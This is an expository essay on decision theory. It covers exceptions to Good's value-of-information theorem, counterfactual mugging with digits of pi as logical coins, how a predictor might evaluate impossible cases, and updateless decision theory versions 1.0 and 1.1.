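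- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalizing and then choose the best act by its new weights.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
- The agent maximises expected utility, and its probabilities are well behaved in certain technical ways.
- The facts that determine the payoffs don't depend on which act the agent chooses, or on whether it looks.

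Ahmed and Salow give an example in which the condition about exclusive answers fails. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent comes to think that the position is probably even, when it is odd. Likewise, whenever the position is even, the agent comes to think that it is probably odd. Suppose that the agent is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that returns $1 if the position is odd and one that returns $1 if it is even. Without looking, the agent would decline both, since each is worth only 50 cents. If it looks, it will buy the losing bet and lose 60 cents, and it can work this out before looking.

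Their description of what one learns from a glance at a clock is contested, as they acknowledge. The clock example matters less for digits of pi, because a finished computation gives one definite digit. But an agent that relies on rough heuristics for mathematics may be in the position of someone glancing at the clock.

The condition about expected utility is also open to dispute. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a small risk of getting nothing and a modest chance of $5 million, but choose the gamble when both options carry a large chance of getting nothing. This pattern, known as the Allais paradox, violates expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow show that people with these preferences will sometimes want to avoid free information, but leave open whether such people are irrational.

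### Discounters who would rather not know

The proof fails for a hyperbolic discounter, because such an agent can't count on its later self to choose what it now thinks best. In 2000 the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that a person with preferences like these may deliberately turn down free information.

I made up a simple numerical example that uses the discount function 1/(1+t) from earlier. On day 10 an agent will be able to smoke a cigarette, which would give it 10 units of pleasure that day and cause either 15 or 40 units of harm on day 11, with equal chance. The agent has all the medical data and could calculate which amount is correct.

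If the agent stays ignorant, it expects a harm of 27.5. On day 10 the harm is a day away and counts for half, or 13.75. That is more than the pleasure of 10, so the agent doesn't smoke. If it has learned that the harm is 15, the harm counts for only 7.5 on day 10, and the agent smokes. On day 0 it disapproves of this, because from there the pleasure is worth 10/11, about 0.91, and the harm 15/12 = 1.25. If the harm is 40, the agent doesn't smoke whether or not it knows. Judged from day 0, then, learning can only change its choice for the worse, so it would rather not look at the data.

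If the milder harm were 5 instead of 15, the agent on day 0 would approve of its later self smoking in that case, so it would want to do the calculation. Ignorance helps only when learning the truth would lead the later self to do something the earlier self would reject even if it also knew the truth. Judged from day 0, smoking is worthwhile whenever the harm is below about 10.9. An agent that could commit to that rule would do at least as well as one that stayed ignorant, and it could use the data.

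### Refining values instead of beliefs

Since Benson-Tilsen describes logical learning as a change of values, a theorem about changing one's values might be a better guide than Good's. London and Mohseni prove such a theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could divide it in several ways, and that the arborist mostly wants the seeds while the baker wants the rind.

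In their model, an agent takes the act it currently likes best and splits it into two finer acts that it had not distinguished before. Suppose that the arborist values a share of the orange at 5. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the two ways of sharing will turn out to be equally good, and a 50% chance that getting the seeds will be worth 8 and getting the rind 2. If she has no idea which share she would get by default, her average estimate is still 5. But she can ask for the seeds if she finds that she prefers them, so she expects

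0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5

from thinking first. London and Mohseni prove that refining is always worth something in expectation, given three assumptions. The agent's present value for the act must equal the average of the values it expects to give it after reflection. The agent must think it possible that the two finer acts will differ in value. And it must not expect to discover that the act is impossible or certain, or that one of its finer versions has no probability at all. If reflection has a cost, and each round is expected to yield less than the one before, the agent should go on until the next round would cost more than it is worth.

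An agent that computes a digit of pi can easily meet the first two assumptions. A bet on "odd" is worth $0 before the computation and will be worth either +$100 or −$100 afterwards, which averages $0. The agent fails the third assumption, because one of the two cases has zero probability once the proof is finished.

There is also a more basic mismatch between the theorem and logical learning. Suppose we split the bet on "odd" into "bet on odd, and the digit is odd" and "bet on odd, and the digit is even". If these were two acts, the agent could choose the winning one, but nobody can ask for the digit to be odd the way the arborist can ask for the seeds. London and Mohseni say they are modelling an agent that specifies more precisely what it is already committed to, which is different from an agent that stops giving weight to a whole world. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to welcome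 or resist a shift caused by logical learning, and Good's conditions remain the ones to check.

### When the payoff depends on one's disposition

Good's theorem fails if someone rewards the agent for how it is disposed to choose. Skyrms shows this with the standard version of Newcomb's problem, in which the big box is closed and contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave behind the small box, which contains $1,000. If the predictor offers a free peek into the big box and is just as accurate about people who get this offer, an evidential agent will decline. It knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and people who take both usually find the big one empty.

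Skyrms blames this on evidential decision theory and thinks a causal version of the theorem can be rescued. Schwarz disagrees, and gives an example in which a causal agent avoids information too. In the example, a psychologist has worked out whether you would pick a black box or a white one if you had no evidence about which to choose, and has put $1 in the box you would pick. Someone who saw where the dollar went hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is correct. You will pick the box with the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

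*Counterfactual mugging* has this structure, and *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to Nesov's original post, moves it into mathematics by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8. An even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks for the $100. An odd digit would have counted as heads. (Commenters doubted whether there is any fact about what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, but suppose for now that Omega has some definite way to decide.)

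Before the agent computes the digit, committing to pay is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, just as with the coin.

It might seem that the agent could do better still by computing the digit first and committing only if the digit is odd. By Good's formula, this would be worth

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000

which is $50 more than committing now. But an agent with this plan would refuse to pay on an even digit, so it isn't the kind of agent that Omega rewards on an odd one. The plan is worth $0. Good's proof picks the best act for each answer separately, and this works only if what the agent gets under one answer doesn't depend on what it would have done under another.

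### How sure the agent can be before binding stops paying

The result depends on the probability p that the digit has the parity Omega rewards. The commitment is worth

$10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p) = $10,100 × p − $100

so it pays when p is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. In general, if Omega asks for c and offers R, the agent should commit when p is above c/(R + c). If Omega asked for $5,000 instead of $100, p would have to be above one third.

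| Probability of the rewarded parity | Value of committing to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $910 |
| 2% | $102 |
| 1% | $1 |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| 0% | −$100 |

If an agent does some of the computation before deciding whether to commit, a row further down this table may apply. Suppose it runs a quick check that gives the right parity 99.5% of the time, and the result is even. The probability of "odd" falls to 0.5%, and a commitment that was worth $4,950 before the check is now worth −$49.50. If the check were right only 99% of the time, the commitment would still be worth $1.

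If the check had come out odd, which was equally likely, p would have risen to 99.5% and the formula would have given $9,949.50. The average of the two results is still $4,950, as it has to be for an agent that trusts its calculations. But the agent can collect the larger sum only if it would also have paid on an even digit. If it commits only after the check says "odd", it will usually refuse to pay when the digit is even, and Omega won't pay an agent it expects to refuse. So an agent that wants the $4,950 has to bind itself before it sees the result of the check.

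The price the agent should pay also depends on how likely it thinks it is to meet Omega. If it puts the chance at one in a thousand, the commitment is worth $4.95, so a contract that costs $5 to draw up would lose money. The price also depends on the 50% being right, which it isn't if someone who already knows the digit decides whether to make the offer.

### Writing a program that will have to choose

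Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* turns the logical coin into a problem about an AI that writes its own successor. The successor will face Omega, which uses the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI receives whatever the successor wins and bears its losses.

The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when Omega asks. Omega asks only if the digit is even, so the successor's extra computing power makes no difference to this choice. If the AI writes "pay", it gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Slepnev points out that this is a bet on the digit at odds of a hundred to one. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi at all should take it.

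The argument is useful because it removes the puzzle about what it means to bind oneself. The AI is choosing between two versions of a program, one with a higher expected value, rather than struggling with a future self that has different opinions. Someone who rejects the conclusion would have to say either that the AI shouldn't bet on mathematics, in which case it should also turn down favourable parity bets, or that writing "pay" doesn't produce the $10,000 when the digit is odd. Whether the second reply works depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

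Slepnev tentatively drew a much larger conclusion. He thought that consistency seems to require an AI to keep a fixed set of weights on mathematical claims for ever, and to go on paying even when the relevant fact has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The bet shows only what an AI should write into its successor while it doesn't know a particular digit. A commenter noted that if the "coin" were something as simple as 1 = 1, the AI would have known the answer in advance and would have had no reason to commit to paying. The successor argument therefore applies only if there was a time when the agent could have made the bet in ignorance.

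Another comment under the post separates the question of what kind of AI one should write from the question of what decision theory one should follow oneself. Slepnev's argument is strong on the first question, but it gives no reason for an agent that already knows the digit, and wasn't programmed to pay, to hand over $100.

### Wei Dai's bargain between two agents

Slepnev was responding to a problem by Wei Dai, in which the agent deals with another agent instead of being paid by Omega. One agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe and the other only about the number of staples. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them gets control. The agent in control can make 10^10 of the thing it wants, or hand the universe over to the other, which can then make 10^20 of what it wants.

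While neither knows the digit, an exchange looks excellent to both. For the paperclip agent:

| | It wins control (weight 0.5) | It loses (weight 0.5) | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep control if they win | 10^10 | 0 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Both hand over control if they win | 0 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 |

Before the agents compute the digit, the exchange is worth ten billion times as much as keeping control. Suppose both then compute it and the paperclip agent has won. It can now have 10^10 paperclips or none. The staple agent has nothing to offer in return, because the world in which it would have returned the favour was never possible, so the paperclip agent keeps everything.

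A reader who discussed the case with Dai found this strange, because learning the digit worsens the agents' prospects whatever the digit is. Good's theorem implies that this should never happen. It happens here because what each agent gets when it loses depends on what the other does when it wins, and the other will cooperate only if it expects the same in return. The reader first defended the winner who keeps everything, changed sides more than once, and finally admitted to not knowing how to make decisions in problems like this.

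Omega has promised to reward an agent that would pay, but the staple agent has promised nothing. If the paperclip agent binds itself to hand over control and the staple agent doesn't, the paperclip agent gets no paperclips in either case, which is worse than the 5 × 10^9 it could expect without binding. If the staple agent will cooperate with probability q when the paperclip agent binds itself, and won't cooperate otherwise, binding yields an expected 0.5 × q × 10^20 paperclips. Binding is therefore better than not binding if q is above 10^10/10^20, or one in ten billion.

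This threshold is low because the loser stands to gain much more than the winner gives up, so almost any prospect of reciprocation seems to be enough. If the loser stood to gain only twice what the winner gives up, q would have to be above one half. But if the staple agent would cooperate regardless, the paperclip agent would do best by keeping control when it wins and accepting the gift when it loses. The ignorant agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each needs a commitment that takes effect only if the other makes one too.

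Some readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* wanted to justify the exchange without appealing to impossible worlds. One suggested that if reality is large enough, many such games are being played, and in about half of them the roles are reversed. The paperclip agent that gives up control would then be cooperating with real staple agents that make paperclips elsewhere. This may well be a good reason to cooperate, but it is a different one, because it would apply just as well if Omega had ignored the digit of pi and given control to whichever agent it found first.

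### Binding one choice and leaving another free

An agent will usually face some choices where knowledge helps and others where a predictor rewards it for ignoring what it knows. Suppose it expects one even-money parity bet of $100 and one encounter with Omega, both depending on digits it can't compute yet but will be able to later. It can bind either choice, both or neither.

| What the agent binds | Parity bet | Omega's offer | Total |
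|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Its side of the parity bet only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both choices | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Its answer to Omega only | $100 | $4,950 | $5,050 |

Selective binding is best because it gets the full value of both. It could not have done worse than the others by the agent's present weights, because an agent that can decide separately for each choice can still bind everything or nothing. Ahmed and Salow rely on the same point when they look for a principle that holds despite the exceptions to Good's theorem. They advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. Learning the answer is only one way to do this. In the parity bet, the agent should not fix its side in advance, but it could write a program that computes the digit and bets on the result. It would then get its $100 without learning the digit.

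Making the payment to Omega depend on the digit isn't free in this sense, because the agent would lose its reward. For each choice, the agent can ask whether its payoff in the odd case would change if it acted differently in the even case. If not, it should leave the choice open until it has done the calculation. If so, it should compare what it would gain by committing with what it would lose.

An agent may not be able to bind so precisely, and might have to choose between a general habit of sticking to what it decided in ignorance and one of acting on what it knows. With one parity bet and one visit from Omega, the first habit is better, at $4,950 against $100. But if the agent expects 50 parity bets for every visit from Omega, acting on what it knows is worth $5,000, while sticking to its earlier decisions is still worth $4,950. An agent that could tell the two kinds of offer apart would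 get $9,950.

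## Checking what the agent would do in the impossible case

The figure of $4,950 depends on Omega being able to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. When a physical coin lands heads, Omega can still work out how the agent would respond to tails, because the coin could have landed that way. But if a digit of pi is odd, it could not have been even. Before an agent pays for a commitment, it needs to know how Omega decides what the agent would do in a case that can't arise.

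The commenter jacobt argued under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that the question may have no answer. In jacobt's version, the agent verifies that the digit is even before Omega asks for money. If the digit is really odd, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid after verifying that it was even, but an agent that checked would have found that it was odd. Another participant conceded the point and added that formulating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

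Impossible cases arise even without Omega. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs counterpossibles for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Counterpossibles are claims about what would follow from something logically impossible. If such an agent is deterministic and knows its own program, then it could never have taken any of the actions it considers and rejects, because its program rules them out.

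### Giving the agent a false answer

The simplest procedure is for Omega to lie to a copy of the agent. If the digit is odd, Omega runs the copy, tells it that the digit is even, and sees whether it pays. Omega is supposed to be perfectly honest, but lying to a copy may be an acceptable exception. jacobt accepted that this makes the problem well defined, provided that the agent doesn't check the digit, because a program responds in a definite way to the message "the digit is even" whether or not the message is true. The digit then works just like a coin, and committing to pay is worth $4,950.

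If the copy can do the calculation, it will catch the lie. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if its calculation malfunctioned and came out even. But jacobt remarked that the agent would then have to doubt its own mental faculties.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega causes the malfunction itself. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5. Omega finds the part of the agent's program that works out whether this digit is even, replaces it with the answer "yes", and runs the altered program. An agent that refuses whenever it calculates an even digit refuses in this test, so it gets no reward even though the digit is odd, while an agent that pays regardless gets $10,000.

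This works well if the program has one subroutine for digits of pi. It is much harder if the relevant knowledge is spread throughout the program, and harder still if the "coin" is whether 1 is even, because that affects almost everything the agent calculates. Critics of the proposal concluded that Omega's answer would then be more or less arbitrary, and that an agent that knew Omega's methods would rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted.

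The agent might also try to detect the alteration by looking for a contradiction between the supposed digit and the rest of mathematics, and pay only if it found one. If Omega altered a single calculation, the agent would pay in the test but not in reality, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. If Omega altered the program thoroughly, the agent would find no contradiction, refuse in the test too, and get nothing. Compared with always paying, the agent therefore risks $4,950 to gain an extra $50.

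An agent that knows about these tests may not need a commitment. When it calculates that the digit is even, it can't rule out that it is the altered copy, which would get the same result. So it may decide to act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay.

### Letting the agent calculate

Omega could instead run the copy unaltered and let it calculate the true digit. Suppose an agent pays only if it calculates that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100 and the agent refuses. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the copy for $100, the copy pays, and Omega rewards the agent. This policy earns nothing if Omega tests the agent on an even digit, but with an unaltered copy it earns an expected $5,000, $50 more than always paying.

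The earlier and later selves agree here, so neither needs to bind the other. If the digit is even, neither wants to pay. If it is odd, the copy can infer that it is in a test, because Omega asks the real agent for money only when the digit is even. The copy can then hand over simulated money, which costs the real agent nothing.

Defenders of the original puzzle reply that Omega is meant to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it does when the digit is odd. If the digit were even, this agent would refuse. That is the intended reading, but it doesn't explain how Omega would work this out. So an agent that is told only that Omega "predicts" its behavior should ask what the copy will be able to calculate.

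### Comparing the lengths of proofs

In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay" are both true and provable. In the thread under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a participant proposed that Omega should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof.

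Suppose the agent's program is "if Omega asks, pay". Omega can prove in a few lines that the agent pays if the digit is even, because this follows directly from the program. To prove that the agent doesn't pay if the digit is even, Omega would have to calculate the digit, find that it is odd, and derive the conclusion from the contradiction. The first proof is far shorter, so Omega concludes that the agent would pay.

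Suppose that the agent calculates the digit and refuses if it is even. If Omega assumes that the digit is even and already knows that the agent calculates correctly, it can quickly prove, without running the calculation, that the agent will get an even digit and refuse. So an agent that always pays gets the reward while one that acts on its calculation doesn't, which makes binding worthwhile again.

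The rule becomes unreliable when it is easy to prove that the digit is odd. If proving what the agent would do takes 1,000 steps and proving that the digit is odd takes a million, Omega can tell which conclusion rests on the agent's program and which on the contradiction. But if somebody finds a 200-step proof that the digit is odd, both conclusions have proofs of just over 200 steps, and Omega's verdict depends on a trivial difference in their lengths. The agent might then lose its reward because of a fact about pi, even if it was always going to pay, and a participant asked why it should be penalised for that.

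One reply in the thread was that the outcome of a logical coin is supposed to be harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. We can use this condition to decide which bargains to take seriously, but the rule still fails for the others. The length of a proof also depends on what one may assume. If an agent adds the digit's parity to its list of known theorems, it can prove the parity in one line. Omega therefore has to compare proofs using only what was known before the calculation.

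*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* turns the comparison into probabilities. The notes describe ideas that Slepnev and Christiano developed at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shorter proofs get more weight, and the weights of rival conclusions are scaled to add up to 1. For example, if each extra step halved the weight, two rival conclusions with proofs of 10 and 13 steps would have probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The weighting is meant to favour "natural" proofs over "spurious" ones, in which a simulation of the agent shows that it doesn't take some action, and absurdities are then derived from supposing that it does.

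A short proof can still give the wrong answer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that gives the agent 5 unless it takes action 1. For action 1, it gives 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Since the axioms are consistent, we would say that action 1 would bring 10. But for the agent in the counterexample, there is a short proof that action 1 brings 0, because taking action 1 would imply that the axioms are inconsistent. A later attempt to restore the link between short proofs and real consequences also failed, according to an update to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

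These failures are more serious for a theory of what would really have happened than for a bargain. If Omega announces that it will compare proofs, the agent only has to predict the result, just as someone who signs a contract containing a strange definition only has to apply it. (*Counterfactual Induction* develops a system that uses proof length to give definite answers about impossible worlds.) But if Omega promises to reward what the agent "would really have done", the agent has no agreed way to work out what the promise is worth.

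### Binding when the procedure is unknown

The table gives the value of two policies before the agent knows the digit, assuming that a copy in a test suspects it is a copy only if its own calculation contradicts Omega.

| How Omega decides what the agent would do | Always pay | Pay only after concluding that the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| It tells a copy that can't check that the digit is even | $4,950 | $0 |
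| It replaces the copy's calculation with "even" | $4,950 | $0 |
| It lets the copy calculate the true digit | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| It compares proofs, and the digit is hard to prove | $4,950 | $0 |
| It compares proofs, and the digit is easy to prove | Unclear | Unclear |

Leaving aside the easy digit, binding costs the agent $50 if Omega lets the copy calculate and gains it $4,950 otherwise. An agent that doesn't know Omega's procedure should therefore bind itself unless it is more than 99% sure that the copy can calculate the true digit. The threshold is this high only because the reward is a hundred times the payment. If Omega asked for $5,000, always paying would be worth $2,500, while acting on the calculation would still be worth $5,000 if the copy could calculate the true digit. The agent should then bind itself only if it is at least 50% sure that Omega uses one of the other procedures.

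Wei Dai's bargain between the paperclip and staple agents has no Omega whose procedure they could look up. Dai thought his problem therefore avoided the difficulty, because how the staple agent judges the paperclip agent in the impossible case is part of the solution and needn't be specified in the problem. This makes the puzzle well posed but harder for the agents, since each has to work out how the other would judge it while the other is doing the same. A participant who tried to follow this through said the recursion was confusing.

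### What to hold fixed

Omega can't rely on probabilities alone to work out what the agent would do on an even digit, even if it knows how likely every combination of digit and action is. An example by Nisan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, shows why.

Suppose someone guesses that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If she had guessed tails, it would still have landed tails. But we could also describe the situation by her guess and whether it was wrong. ("Wrong" here is the XOR of the guess and the coin, which is true when exactly one of the two is heads.) If we change her guess to tails and keep it true that she guessed wrong, the coin must have landed heads.

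The second answer is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If the coin is fair and her guess has no connection to it, then whether she guesses wrong is also fifty-fifty and statistically independent of what she guesses. We reject the second answer because we know that her guess has no causal effect on the coin. Nisan called a concept of counterfactuals "thin" if it allows both answers and "thick" if it picks out the right one, and thought that nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for uncertainty about mathematics.

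We can do the same to Omega. Suppose the digit is odd, the agent has committed to paying, and Omega wants to know what would happen if the digit were even. If Omega holds the agent's commitment fixed, the agent pays. But it is also true that either the agent would pay or the digit is even, but not both. If Omega holds that fixed instead and makes the digit even, the agent doesn't pay. If Omega reasoned this way, it would give committed agents nothing and reward those that refuse, so a commitment would be worth −$50 and a refusal $5,000.

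One suggestion is to hold the simpler fact fixed. This gives the right answer for the coin, but which fact is simpler depends on where one starts. If we take "she guessed wrong" as basic, "the coin landed tails" becomes the compound statement. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* raises the possibility that a counterfactual alone has no unique answer, and that we may need to know the context in which someone is asking. The terms of a bargain can provide that context. If, under the terms, Omega holds the agent's program fixed and changes only the digit, the agent can ignore the silly answer.

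### Where the weights come from

Even if Omega's procedure is clear, the agent still has to decide how much weight to give the impossible case. One version of the mugging settles this by stipulating that the agent cares equally about two programs, each containing a description of the other, and wants to maximise its total winnings. In the first program, the agent decides whether to pay the predictor $10, and the predictor does nothing. In the second, the agent does nothing, and the predictor decides whether to pay the agent $100 based on what the agent does in the first. Paying yields −$10 + $100 = $90 and refusing yields nothing, so the agent pays.

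The arithmetic is correct, but a critic replied that equal concern makes sense only if the problem's description includes it. Otherwise we don't know where it comes from. With a physical coin, we could point to its fairness. But if the coin is a digit of pi, one of the two programs describes a world that can't exist, and we can't learn from the digit how much that world should count.

The weights can reverse the verdict. Consider a version where Omega calculates the first digit of 2^65536. If it is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. The digit is 2, and the agent knows this. With equal weights, committing to pay would be worth 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50. But the leading digits of very large numbers often follow Benford's law, which gives digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). By this rule the first digit is even only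 39.11% of the time, and paying is worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57

To get this number, the agent has to imagine not knowing something it knows, and then ask what it would have believed. It also has to ask whether Omega would still make the offer if the digit were odd. Omega's program specifies what Omega does when the digit is odd, but it doesn't guarantee that Omega would exist in that case.

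The agent should also ask why Omega chose this fact. A participant under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* observed that Omega's motives can't affect how a fair coin lands, but Omega may have picked a particular digit of pi because it is even. The participant would accept the bargain if Omega could prove that its choice had nothing to do with the answer. For instance, Omega might look at the tenth digit because people have ten fingers, and offer a reward if it is 0, 2 or 5 because of where certain letters come in the alphabet. The chance of a reward should then count as 0.3, even though anyone can look up the tenth digit.

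The same participant suggested that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to check for an odd or an even digit. Omega could also choose the digit's position at random. Since the 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, "what if the digit had been odd?" could then mean "what if Omega had asked about the next digit?" Either change removes the impossible case, because the alternative now involves a different toss or position rather than different mathematics. An agent that can negotiate should ask for terms like these.

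### Caring about statements and caring about worlds

Slepnev suggested that an AI's permanent weights on mathematical statements would record how much its creator cared about each logical possibility. A commenter called this a type error, because an agent cares about what a statement describes. We can extend our concern for the physical world to the abstract structures that mathematical statements describe, but it doesn't follow that we should care about the statements themselves. On this view, an agent might have a prior over structures and use statements to express it, but a prior over statements would confuse the descriptions with the structures.

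This is another reason not to take "caring" literally for logical facts, but the objection is weaker against the bet. Before the calculation, the agent gives "even" a weight of 0.5 because it doesn't know which structure the statement describes, and it can use that weight to choose a commitment without caring about statements. The difficulty arises after the calculation, when somebody asks the agent to keep using the weight.

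According to another objection in the thread, keeping the weight is harder for a digit than for a coin. An updateless agent normally starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and treats an observation as showing where it is in that collection. If it opens a box and finds it empty, it learns that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty, but the worlds where the box is full are still in the collection. If it calculates a digit of pi, it learns what every working calculator in every world will display. This is information about the collection itself, so the agent now values its whole strategy differently.

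The commenter compared this to an agent discovering what its own utility function is. They said they didn't know how the agent should balance its earlier and later views, but thought it should probably refuse to pay.

The comparison gives more reason to defer to the later self, but the earlier and later selves can still conflict. Suppose an agent works for one of two charities, and a sealed letter says which. Omega has read the letter. If it names the first charity, Omega asks the agent to give up $100 of that charity's money. If it names the second, Omega gives the second charity $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid in the other case. Before opening the letter, the agent would commit to paying. After reading that it works for the first charity, it would rather refuse. So the agent has a reason to bind itself even though it is learning what its goals are.

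### A checklist for a given bargain

An agent that is considering a commitment can go through these questions in order:

1. Would its payoff under one answer change if it acted differently under the other? If not, it should do the calculation and then choose.
2. Does it still not know the fact, and is the fact much harder to prove than what its own program will do? If it already knows the answer, it can no longer make the bet in ignorance.
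3. Can the other party use a coin, or pick the digit at random? If so, the agent can treat the bargain as an ordinary counterfactual mugging.
4. How will the other party decide what the agent would do in the impossible case? If a copy will calculate the true digit, the agent should stay free. If the other party can't describe any procedure, the agent should estimate the chance r that a commitment would earn the reward.
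5. Who chose the fact, and would the offer exist if the answer were different? The agent should adjust p, its probability for the rewarded answer, if someone may have chosen the fact to its disadvantage. It should lower r if the offer might not exist in the rewarded case.
6. Is p × r × R − (1 − p) × c greater than the cost of the commitment plus whatever the agent could expect if it stayed free? Here R is the reward and c is the payment. With p at 0.5, a reward of $10,000 and a payment of $100, an r of 20% makes the commitment worth $950. At an r of 1% it is worth nothing.

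## Choosing a policy once, from a fixed prior

An agent that relies on this checklist must apply it to every bargain before learning the relevant fact. If it overlooks a bargain, its later self will refuse to pay and it will lose the reward. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant to make such separate commitments unnecessary. An agent that follows UDT always does what it would have wanted to commit to doing, even if it never considered the situation beforehand. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev calls this one of the main selling points of such theories. The idea works well for problems involving coins and boxes, but nobody has yet shown how to carry it out for logical facts.

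### Taking the observation out of the calculation

Let p be the agent's prior, u its utility, o what it has observed and a an action. E_p(u | ...) is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, and "argmax" picks the option that makes it largest. An agent that uses its updated beliefs, as in evidential decision theory, chooses

a* = argmax over a of E_p(u | a, o)

In counterfactual mugging, o is "the coin landed tails". Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so the agent refuses.

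Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, changes what follows the bar:

π*(o) = argmax over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is the agent's own policy, and "π*(o) = a" means "I do a if I observe o". The agent uses the observation to tell which choice it is facing, but evaluates that choice with the weights it had before the toss. Paying on tails is therefore still worth $4,950, so the agent pays without having signed an agreement beforehand.

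In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. Counterfactual mugging has two possible runs, one for each side of the coin. The agent cares about both, and a single answer affects both, because Omega predicts in one run what the algorithm would answer in the other. The agent still considers both runs after it learns which one it is in, and it can ignore a run only if its answer makes no difference there.

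An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states a probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score, as judged before any draw, is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. After drawing one red ball, the agent says 4/9, just as an agent that updated its beliefs would.

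### The $10 or $20 game

UDT 1.0 evaluates one response at a time, which can lead an agent to work against itself. abramdemski and JoshuaFox give an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

| Policy | Payoff |
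|---|---|
| Take $10 whatever the coin shows | $10 |
| Take $20 whatever the coin shows | $20 |
| Take $10 on heads and $20 on tails | $0 |
| Take $20 on heads and $10 on tails | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent thinks that it would have taken $20 on tails with probability q, and that its choice on heads is no evidence about its choice on tails. Taking $20 is worth 20q, and taking $10 is worth 10 × (1 − q), so $20 is better only if q is above one third. If q is 0.2, the agent compares $4 with $8 and takes the $10. It reasons the same way on tails, so it was right to think it would probably take $10 there, and it ends up with $10 when it could have had $20.

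Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π* = π)

The agent compares the four rows of the table, picks the second, and takes $20 whatever it sees.

### Why later selves have nothing to dispute

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that a UDT 1.1 agent can search for the best policy before it observes anything. If it remembers the result, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. A later self that sees tails looks up "tails" in the policy and takes the action listed there. It has learned which observation occurred, but its earlier self already chose an action for each possible observation.

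This works because the first agent already knows all the mathematics it will ever know. The standard models assume that it can work out every consequence of its beliefs from the start, so it can list everything it might observe and calculate how well each policy would do. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, so an agent that makes one yes-or-no choice after seeing them has 2^1,024 possible policies. A large enough computer could, in principle, compare them all.

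A commenter under Dai's post proposed programming an AI to do whatever its creator would have written in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power. This gives the right answer when Omega tosses a coin, because no amount of computing would have told the creator how the coin would land. But when Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead, a creator with that much computing power would know the digit, and would write "refuse" if it were even. The table therefore has to come from an agent that hasn't done the mathematics, but such an agent can't complete the table.

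A policy chosen once can handle a single digit. "Pay Omega whatever you calculate" covers both answers, as does "calculate the digit and bet on the result". But a policy that replaces all separate commitments has to cover everything the later self might ever work out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes what goes wrong.

It isn't clear what inputs such a policy should map to actions. An agent that thinks for an hour may prove nothing and still change many of its probabilities. Demski and his co-authors therefore treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But the list grows as the agent thinks, and a statement listing all of tomorrow's probabilities would be far longer than any statement to which the agent assigns a probability today.

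The early agent also can't judge what to put in each row, because its probabilities may be almost arbitrary before it has had time to think. If it happens to give "odd" a probability of 0.5%, it writes "refuse", though a little more thought might have raised that probability to 50% and made paying worthwhile.

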